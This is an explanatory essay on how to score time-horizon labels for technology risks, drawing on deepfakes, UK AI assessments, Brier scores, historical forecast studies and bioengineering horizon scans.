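# Time-horizon labels for emerging technology risks: how well they have held up

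## What a time-horizon label claims and how it can be checked

Governments, companies and researchers often sort the risks of a new technology by when they expect each one to matter. A horizon label is any statement that places a risk in time. Some labels give a date or a range of years, but many are only a word such as "near-term", "long-term" or "speculative". People use them to decide what to work on now and what can wait, so a wrong label can have serious consequences. Experts have been labelling risks from biotechnology, cyber attacks, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. Many of the older labels refer to periods that have now passed, so it is possible to check how often the risks appeared when predicted.

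The question is harder than it looks, because "turned up" can mean several things.

### One risk, three arrivals

Deepfakes are realistic video forgeries made with AI, usually by putting one person's face on another person's body. At the end of 2018, Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, saw good reasons to believe that they would "not be a threat in the near future" and might never be a significant one. None had appeared in that year's US midterm elections, and Hwang was betting that they would play no significant part in 2020 either. In June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, had wagered a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. Crootof seems to have lost the wager, which, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018),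 required the video to pass two million views before anyone debunked it.

Deepfakes first appeared in 2017, according to Fortune (2020), so the capability already existed when Hwang wrote. Harm to individuals had begun too. Most early deepfakes put celebrities' heads on the bodies of pornographic actors, and Knowable Magazine recounts that somebody made one of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in April 2018.

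Large-scale harm took longer and came through fraud, which was not what Hwang and Crootof were betting on. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related scams separately. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That total includes cloned voices, fake profiles and forged identity documents as well as video, so the share due to deepfakes is unknown. The FBI also warned that the total may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in only $632 million.

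Diálogo Político (2025) judged earlier warnings about AI-generated content in the 2024 elections "overblown or at least premature". In most of those elections there was little such content, few people saw it, and it did not sway the result.

A risk can be said to arrive when the capability exists, when a first harmful incident occurs, or when large-scale harm occurs. Hwang's label was already out of date for the capability and for harm to individuals. For elections, it held up well through 2024. For fraud, the verdict depends on whether seven years counts as the near future, which nobody specified in 2018.

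Large-scale harm also needs a threshold, and it is easy to set one loosely. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes catastrophic AI risks as ones that might involve over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage. A few paragraphs later, the committee concludes that such risks will probably not materialise in the next three years, but it uses a higher threshold of thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 1,500 people and cost £2 billion would meet the first threshold but arguably not the second.

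### Dates, bands and conditions

A label with a date is the easiest kind to check. In October 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* assessed that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Even this label is ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last, and elsewhere the document refers to the next 18 months, which would end in spring 2025. "Fully" also needs a definition before anyone can judge whether the event happened. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for a ruling, by criteria fixed beforehand, on whether an event occurred. Crootof's threshold of two million views was a crude criterion of this kind.

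A time band gives a range of years. For example, the House of Lords committee judged it "almost certain" that no existential risk from AI (a risk to the survival of humanity) would materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that none would within ten.

Bands with the same name can differ a lot in length. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, "near-term" means the next two years. In *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* (Lee, Calvin and colleagues, 2023), the summary volume of the UN's climate panel, "near-term" means the period up to 2040 and "long-term" means one that runs to 2100 and beyond. A risk ten years away would therefore be near-term in the climate report but not in the cyber report.

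Some time bands rank the severity of risks rather than forecast their timing, and it is hard to see what event would prove such a ranking wrong. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* asks respondents how severe risks will be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th on the two-year list and 5th on the ten-year list, but this doesn't necessarily mean that respondents expect the harms to come later. The Forum suggests that the two-year rank is low because respondents may see AI harms as distant, or because they may have filed them under more current risks such as misinformation. When asked for the top risk of 2026, 4% of respondents chose adverse AI outcomes, enough for 8th place.

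Conditional labels, such as "high risk at 2°C of warming", tie a risk to a condition and give no year. Another example comes from a UK government discussion paper on advanced AI, in which an existential threat would require systems that outpace the safeguards against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Such a label can be tested only once its condition holds. Anyone who wants a date has to add a forecast of when that will happen, and either forecast can be wrong. If a risk arrives at exactly 2°C but ten years later than expected, the error is in the emissions forecast rather than the label.

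### Words with no date

"Long-term" and "speculative" are harder to check than any of these, because they lack a number and can mean several things at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from research on AI ethics and argued that the words combine four things: capabilities (whether the issue comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems), impacts (when the effects on society occur), certainty (how well people understand the issue) and extremity (how large the effect might be).

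A single definition can mix timing, capability and certainty. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh combined timing with certainty when they wrote of "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain".

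This matters for checking labels because the four things can vary independently. An algorithm already in use may entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term in capability and long-term in impact. In 2018, deepfakes already existed and already had victims, but their effect on elections was doubtful. Someone who called deepfake interference in elections "speculative" that year might have meant only that the evidence was thin, which is compatible with the harm arriving the following spring. A reader who took "speculative" to mean "far off" would have attributed a time horizon to the speaker that the speaker never gave.

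Prunkl and Whittlestone have a good example of an argument that went wrong this way. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on their coming soon. Etzioni had, in effect, rebutted a date that Bostrom had not set. (The wider dispute over present and future AI harms has a good deal of this in it.)

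The evidence here is a handful of quoted definitions, which show that researchers mix these meanings but not how often. Both authors concede that the four dimensions also overlap, since anyone looking for very large effects will probably have to accept more speculative questions. Still, it seems right that anyone scoring a label such as "speculative" must first find out whether it expresses distance in time or doubt. The label can then be checked only if it comes with a date, in the case of distance, or a probability, in the case of doubt. This sort of vagueness is among the obstacles that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser met when trying to score old technology forecasts.

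### The possible verdicts

Suppose a label does have a period attached, and a stage of arrival. There are six possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|
| On time | The risk reached the named stage within the labelled period |
| Early | It got there before the label allowed, including any arrival inside a "not within three years" window |
| Late | It got there after the period had ended |
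| Not yet due | The period is still running and the risk has not arrived |
| False alarm | The risk was not real, and would have come to nothing even if nobody had acted |
| Prevented | The risk was real, and somebody's action stopped it |

A label is hard to judge if its period ends and nothing has happened. The risk may still arrive late, or it may have been a false alarm or been prevented. False alarms and prevented disasters look the same afterwards, because in both cases a warning was followed by no disaster. Telling them apart depends on what would have happened without the safeguards, which nobody observes. Investigators can only gather indirect evidence, by looking for attempts that the safeguard stopped, comparing places with and without the safeguard, or testing whether the feared mechanism works at all.

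The consumer technology site Techlicious, for example, leans towards the view that harm from political deepfakes in the 2024 elections was prevented. It says that when a deepfake begins to spread, someone almost always debunks it quickly, often within minutes, and platforms can then label it, show it to fewer people or delete it. If that were the main explanation, debunkers should have had plenty of fakes to catch, but Diálogo Político found hardly any in most elections. The prospect of quick exposure may have deterred people from trying, but this is difficult to test because deterrence leaves no failed attempts to count.

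In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether fake video is unusually persuasive, using new political deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. Subjects found the deepfakes about as credible as false claims in text or audio. This supports the label "false alarm", at least for the warning that video would fool people as nothing had before. In a follow-up task, however, subjects often took authentic videos for fakes when the videos showed a politician of their own party in a scandal, a harm that counting forgeries would miss.

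"Late" is another possible reading. In 2026 an AI-generated attack ad ran in a US House primary that the sitting member, Thomas Massey, lost by ten percentage points. The Washington Times (2026) called a direct link between the ad and the result "quite debatable", and the race also had record advertising spending. On present evidence, "false alarm" fits the 2024 elections better than "prevented", and "late" remains open.

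### Scoring labels that carry a probability

Many labels come with a probability, or with a word that stands for one. In that case "right" and "wrong" are too blunt. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance has not made a mistake if it happens. The usual tool is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

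$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives every event a 50% probability scores 0.25.

The hacking assessment can serve as an example. On the UK government's scale "unlikely" means 25–35%, so take 30%:

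- if AI did not fully automate hacking in time, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09;
- if it did, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

Squaring the gap means that forecasters get their best (lowest) score, on average, by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest when $p$ equals $q$.

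Much of the difficulty comes from converting words into numbers. Lee and colleagues use "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%, so if an "unlikely" event occurs, the score could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1. Sometimes the converted numbers contradict each other. The House of Lords committee saw a "remote chance" of existential risks materialising, and thought it highly likely that they would not do so within a decade. On the government's scale, a remote chance is 0–5%, while "highly likely not" leaves a 10–20% chance that they will. The chance within ten years would then exceed the chance of their ever materialising, so presumably the committee was not using that scale. Some wording is also compatible with any outcome, such as the UK assessment's statement that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content".

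A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a sound forecast of 30% will sometimes score badly by chance. With many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 30%, about thirty should happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, for example by learning that events of some kind happen one time in ten and then answering 10% for every new case.

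That one-in-ten figure is a base rate, meaning how often events of a kind have happened in the past. Experts ought to beat it. Answering 10% every time earns a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A panel of specialists that scores 0.12 on the same events did worse than the base rate, though better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

The "no change" rule is even simpler. It predicts that whatever has not happened yet will not happen in the coming period. On the same events it scores 0.10, which also beats the panel. Hwang's bet on the 2020 elections was close to a no-change forecast, since it assumed that deepfakes would be absent from the next election because they had been absent from the last. The rule does well because, in most years, most of the events people fear do not happen. However, it misses every event that happens for the first time, and those are the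 events people want horizon labels to predict.

Base rates have a related problem when the risk is new, because an event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a rough fix. It adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, so ten elections without a decisive deepfake imply a 1 in 12 chance of one in the eleventh. The rule treats all eleven elections as alike, which is doubtful when deepfakes improve every year.

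### Which labels get counted

All of this assumes that somebody has a fair collection of labels to score. A look back at old warnings rarely starts with one.

People remember vivid cases, such as a famous panic that fizzled out or a famous expert who dismissed something a year before it happened. They are less likely to remember ordinary forecasts. The UK assessment that covered automated hacking also said that openly available AI models were "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and that private companies would remain the key players. Few people will mention those forecasts, whether they proved right or wrong. A reviewer who relies on memory will therefore collect extreme cases, and experts will look alarmist or blind depending on which ones the reviewer knows. Deepfakes are also a vivid case and would make a poor sample on their own. A reviewer can avoid this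 problem by choosing the documents by a rule before looking at the outcomes, and then scoring every statement in them.

Leaving out risks that are not yet due biases a review towards early arrivals. Suppose experts label ten risks "about 20 years away", and the labels are good: the risks will arrive between year 8 and year 32, with as many early as late. A reviewer in year 12 finds that two have arrived and sets the other eight aside as not yet due. Because both settled cases were early, the reviewer wrongly concludes that experts always put risks too far in the future.

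The direction of the error depends on how the label is worded. "This will happen by 2030" can come true at any time but can fail only when 2030 is over, so until then all the settled cases are successes. The reverse is true of "This will not happen within three years". The House of Lords committee's three-year judgement on catastrophic risk, from February 2024, could have been proved wrong from the day it appeared, but nobody can confirm it until early 2027. A fair comparison should either include only labels whose periods have ended or count the pending ones as risks that have taken at least this long, which is how medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive when a trial closes.

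## Scored collections of long-range technology forecasts

A few researchers have published studies in which judges assessed what became of every forecast on an old list. This avoids relying on only the vivid cases people remember. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for such studies covering forecasts at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser found few and thought it difficult to learn much from any of them. Many of the forecasts were vague, hardly any came with a probability, there was usually no baseline to compare the hit rate with, and the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. These criticisms are fair, but they weaken some studies more than others, and a few findings hold up reasonably well.

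### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which names 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the scale, which ran from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) through "Okay" and "Not Yet" down to "What?" ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was "Okay" or better.

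The panel rated satellite broadcasts to home receivers and pervasive business use of computers among the best forecasts. It ranked human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles near the bottom. Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%.

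The 45% score is hard to judge because nobody in 1967 asked another group of informed people about the same innovations. Kahn and Wiener do seem to have been overconfident, though. They said they agreed with about 90 to 95% of the forecasts on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. A second list in the book supports this reading. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds as high as five to one in favour (83%), so anything on the first list should have been likelier still.

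If Kahn and Wiener had assigned a 90% probability to each of their hundred forecasts, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They might object to this exercise, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. But anyone in 1967 who planned around their "very likely" would have been wrong more often than not, and even more often outside computing.

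Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they counted as correct, partly because some forecasts were vaguely worded. They agreed most on forecasts with a clear meaning, such as satellite broadcasting, and least on items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

### Whether and when

Albright's panel mostly judged whether something had happened by 2000. A horizon label usually claims more than that, because it also says roughly when.

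Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead.

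A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the named year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had a window from 1997 to 2003, and one made in 1990 for 2010 had a window from 2004 to 2016. The long forecasts did worse despite their wider windows.

Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. Experts, however, named the most events that did eventually happen, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting if something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is awkward for horizon labels, since most of them come from experts. The errors ran about equally in both directions, which rules out a simple correction such as adding five years to every date. (The balance would tip towards lateness if it left out events that still have not happened.)

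The TechCast project reports more favourable results. It predicts the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and reports average errors of about three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts made ten years ahead. However, experts also seem to have decided when a technology had reached that level, so the check was not very independent.

Muehlhauser commissioned the team behind Fye's study to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone. The team registered its plan for that study, Mullins (2018), in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to adjust their methods after seeing the results. Some of the forecasts were vague. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that beats people at chess would count. Others were clear enough, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars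 would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

Mullins also read every forecast as a claim that an event would first occur in about a given year, which led to odd verdicts. Under this reading, a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 would be scored as badly wrong if the 400th city had passed that mark in 1988, even though the forecast would be true as written. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study, though other researchers could rescore its forecasts by a different method.

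Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. The average score was 0.76.

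Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14% could come from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti treated 2020 as a deadline and counted anything earlier as a hit. If someone in 1995 had forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2008, they would score the forecast as a success. Under Fye's rule, the window would open only in mid-2012, so the same forecast would fail for being too early. Early arrival is rarely a problem for a useful invention, but for a risk it is the more harmful error, because whoever relied on the label will not have a safeguard ready.

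The military study also used the easiest of the three stages of arrival. A system counted as available if someone in any technologically developed country had built it and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or begun using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army fields a weapon depends on politics and war as well as on technology. They also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a line of research that has progressed and remains active, but almost any forecast about a popular technology would seem to pass that test.

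The scoring was harsh in other respects. Many of the original forecasts had said only that a system was possible if research went well, but Kott and Perconti reworded them as unqualified predictions. They also scored the list in 2018, when systems that did not yet exist still had two years to appear.

A small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) followed up a 1981 Delphi survey, a type of survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The experts predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do that well only about 5% of the time.

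A coin flip is a weak baseline, though. Always predicting no change would have been right for 4 to 14 of the scenarios. It would have been right for 4 if the experts' five errors were all events they did not expect, and for 14 if the errors were all predicted events that failed to happen. So the experts may have done far better than that rule or slightly worse.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

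*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), published after Muehlhauser's review, is the study least open to his objections. It scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The study had precise questions, answers given as probabilities, and two baselines.

Forecasters estimated the likelihood that each of about twenty countries or groups would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The first round had 13 forecasters and the second had 34. Some specialised in the topic, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

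One baseline was the no-change rule. The other gave every case the base rate for its period, calculated from actual outcomes by 2022. Nobody could have known that rate in 1997, so this baseline is harder to beat than it seems. The Brier scores were as follows (lower is better).

| Topic and period | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
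| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists at both 10 and 25 years. In the 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups forecast border changes more accurately than the base rate, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of only 37%.

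Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists' forecasts on nuclear weapons were slightly too high on average, but less so than those of non-specialists. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, both groups' forecasts were somewhat too low on average. The researchers had suspected beforehand that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study.

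This is probably the best evidence that anyone can predict decades ahead when a danger will arrive, but it is weak. Only three countries crossed the nuclear threshold (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and India had already exploded a device in 1974. The two rounds involved 15 specialists in total, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of a technology that changes every year.

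The forecasters also had trouble with long periods. If the risk is steady, a 20% chance in five years compounds to 1 − 0.8² = 36% in ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% in 25. Most of those who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave figures for longer periods that were below what compounding implies. Readers could make the same mistake with a label such as "unlikely in the next five years" by assuming that the event is also unlikely over a much longer period.

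The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. Specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. No attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.85 against 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's probability for a rare catastrophe is accurate, because a single event can overturn that record. For such cases, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster far more for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

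### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes a more favourable view of long-range forecasting in general. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and often met the objection that people are bad at predicting such things. To test this, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because the three were famous for entertaining fiction, they were a fairer test than people known for correct predictions.

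Some of the predictions look very good, such as Asimov's in 1964 that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But that same year he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Among predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

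Karnofsky thinks one could call this mediocre but not hopeless, and he views Kahn and Wiener's list similarly. They were overconfident, but that doesn't mean they had nothing useful to say about the future. On this view, being right nearly half the time about things that were not obvious is respectable.

Dan Luu, a programmer who had scored a different set of futurists, replied that Karnofsky keeps rounding up and that near misses should count as misses. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, and if all of them count as wrong, the three rates drop to 35%, 40% and 28%. Luu also found that some predictions scored as correct had little content, such as a remark that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity.

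The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 are also disputed. Karnofsky cited volunteers' ratings in which false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, and called Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu reexamined the raw ratings and found that only 3 of the 105 predictions averaged out as "true". Luu's own scores were 7% for a list of Kurzweil's predictions, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the futurist Patrick Dixon. People with deep knowledge of one industry did much better, but Luu concedes having picked them from memory, which makes it easy to select people whose predictions succeeded.

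Much of this is a dispute about how strictly to score predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model apply Arb's scoring to one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score. Scoring leaves so much room for judgement that the difference between 35% and 44% means little.

Luu seems right that the percentages overstate the futurists' accuracy. Karnofsky's distinction between overconfidence and ignorance still holds, and Albright's 80% for computing is a reasonable example of it. But neither side has a baseline. A worse problem for horizon labels is that most of the Arb predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions were technical, difficult, clearly dated and clearly right or wrong, and 11 of those were right.

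### Why computing was easier

Albright's 80% for computers and communication is broadly consistent with two other studies. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than other forecasts. Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles.

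The military list slightly exaggerates that difference because it includes forecasts that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would be available alongside forecasts that they would not, so about half of those four forecasts had to fail. Leaving them out would raise the physical average to between 0.67 and 0.72, still well below 0.87.

Albright's explanation is that computing had "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" that were already visible in 1967. A little arithmetic shows why this would help. If a product becomes practical once computing is $R$ times cheaper, and the price halves every $h$ years, the wait is

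$$T = h \log_2 R$$

If the price of computing halves every two years, a product that needs computing to be 1,000 times cheaper is about 20 years away. If it turns out to need computing to be 2,000 times cheaper, it arrives only two years later. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what the product requires and still get the date nearly right. An error in the halving time matters more. If the price halves every two and a half years instead, the 20-year wait becomes 25. Kahn and Wiener had no such quantity to extrapolate for human hibernation, so they were guessing at a discovery.

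Albright offered this as a hypothesis. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious", and Fye's data could not explain it either. Some of the gap may come from loosely worded forecasts, such as "pervasive business use of computers", which many different outcomes would satisfy.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' earlier cost estimates for six energy technologies with simple models that extend past trends. The models started from various past years and projected costs to 2019, using either the passage of time or the amount of the technology already installed. Overall, they came closer to the actual 2019 costs than the experts did, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. A trend-based forecast can therefore be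 more accurate than expert judgement and still give a date that is too late.

Kurzweil's record suggests that trends can also mislead in the other direction. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year annually within ten years. According to Luu, the real gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would become much cheaper but wrongly concluded that households would have many of them.

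### From useful inventions to risks

Kahn and Wiener, and the military authors after them, mostly forecast things that somebody wanted to build, so their record is mainly about capability. A risk label usually concerns harm, which also requires an accident or successful deliberate misuse of the capability. Deepfakes existed by 2017 but had made little difference to most elections by 2024, a case rather like Dixon's phone lines. People may be able to use a good trend forecast to estimate how early a harm could begin, but they need a separate forecast of when it will begin.

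Governments also spend money to prevent dangers, so a predicted disaster that doesn't happen may have been prevented. This makes risks different from useful technologies, which companies and armies pay to develop. Of the forecasts here, only those about nuclear weapons and borders resemble risk labels in this way. On average, specialists overestimated the 25-year chance of new nuclear powers by about four percentage points and non-specialists by about six, which could reflect either excessive worry or successful diplomacy.

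The evidence supports giving more weight to a dated forecast when the capability depends on a quantity that people have measured for years, such as the price of computing, than when it depends on a discovery. It does not show that cyber and AI risks are generally easier to date than biological ones. The distinction could favour some labels in biotechnology, for instance where the main barrier is a cost that has been falling, and count against some in AI. The evidence does not bear directly on what attackers will do.

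Finally, Albright started from existing predictions, as did Kott and Perconti, so neither study counts technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 therefore measures how often the expected weapons appeared, but not how many unexpected ones did. They regard this as a profound limitation of their work and warn that a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. They also left nuclear, chemical and biological weapons off their list.

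## Horizon scans that sort emerging issues into time bands

Kott and Perconti worried about the weapons that nobody had forecast. Horizon scans are meant to reduce such surprises. A panel collects little-known issues that might become important and picks the ones most worth watching.

The best-known series of horizon scans covers nature conservation and began in 2009. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, trace its origins to 2006, when President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, although they might have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

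### From 70 candidates to 20

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) applied the conservation method to a field with more obvious security risks.

1. Each of 27 participants from the UK and US submitted two to five issues. Merging the duplicates left 70.
2. Participants anonymously scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a blend of plausibility, novelty and potential impact over roughly the next 20 years. They also noted whether they had already heard of it.
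3. The organisers ranked the issues by average score and took 34 forward, including a few that participants had asked to keep or add.
4. Two or three people, generally not specialists in the topic, looked for evidence on each issue.
5. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed each issue and then scored it again in private.
6. The 20 top-scoring issues made the final list, after one merger and a vote to drop brain–machine interfaces as outside the subject.

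Some people give high scores to everything, so the organisers standardised the scores before averaging them. If a participant's scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a raw score $x$ becomes $z = (x - m)/s$. A 700 from someone who averages 650 with a standard deviation of 50 counts the same as a 500 from someone who averages 300 with a standard deviation of 200.

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from six continents, who narrowed 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The researchers also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and four of their nine reached the final list.

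The private scoring and rescoring, borrowed from Delphi surveys, should stop the group from following its most senior or talkative members, but it does not produce much agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.15 for the first round in 2017. Wintle and colleagues call this substantial. The agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is low.

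In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds, and they are probably right. The change in rankings also suggests that another group might have chosen a rather different list, especially as only 25 of the 38 participants attended the workshop.

Wintle and colleagues left out extreme risks from small malicious groups because bioengineers already discussed them widely, and they left out other issues as too improbable or too far off. The list is therefore not a ranking of dangers, and a risk missing from it could still be serious and near-term.

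Wintle and colleagues assigned the time bands last, when they "roughly grouped" the 20 issues by their relevance in under 5 years, 5 to 10 years, or more than 10 years. Neither paper describes a vote on the bands, or any estimate of dates or probabilities behind them. Kemp and colleagues considered collecting uncertainty estimates along with the scores but decided against it, partly because experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty. The anonymous scoring therefore gives little support to the time bands, though it does support the choice of issues.

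Wintle and colleagues call "relevance" "a subjective and fuzzy measure" of how directly, and by extension how soon, an issue could measurably interact with risks to society. Three years later, Kemp and colleagues reprinted the 2017 list with its issues grouped by "likely timeline for realisation", which sounds much more like a forecast.

### Ten years after the first conservation scan

The 2009 conservation scan had no time bands, but its organisers later checked how its issues had developed. In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues found widespread effects from five of the 15 issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. Effects were moderate for six issues and low for one, and the other three had not emerged.

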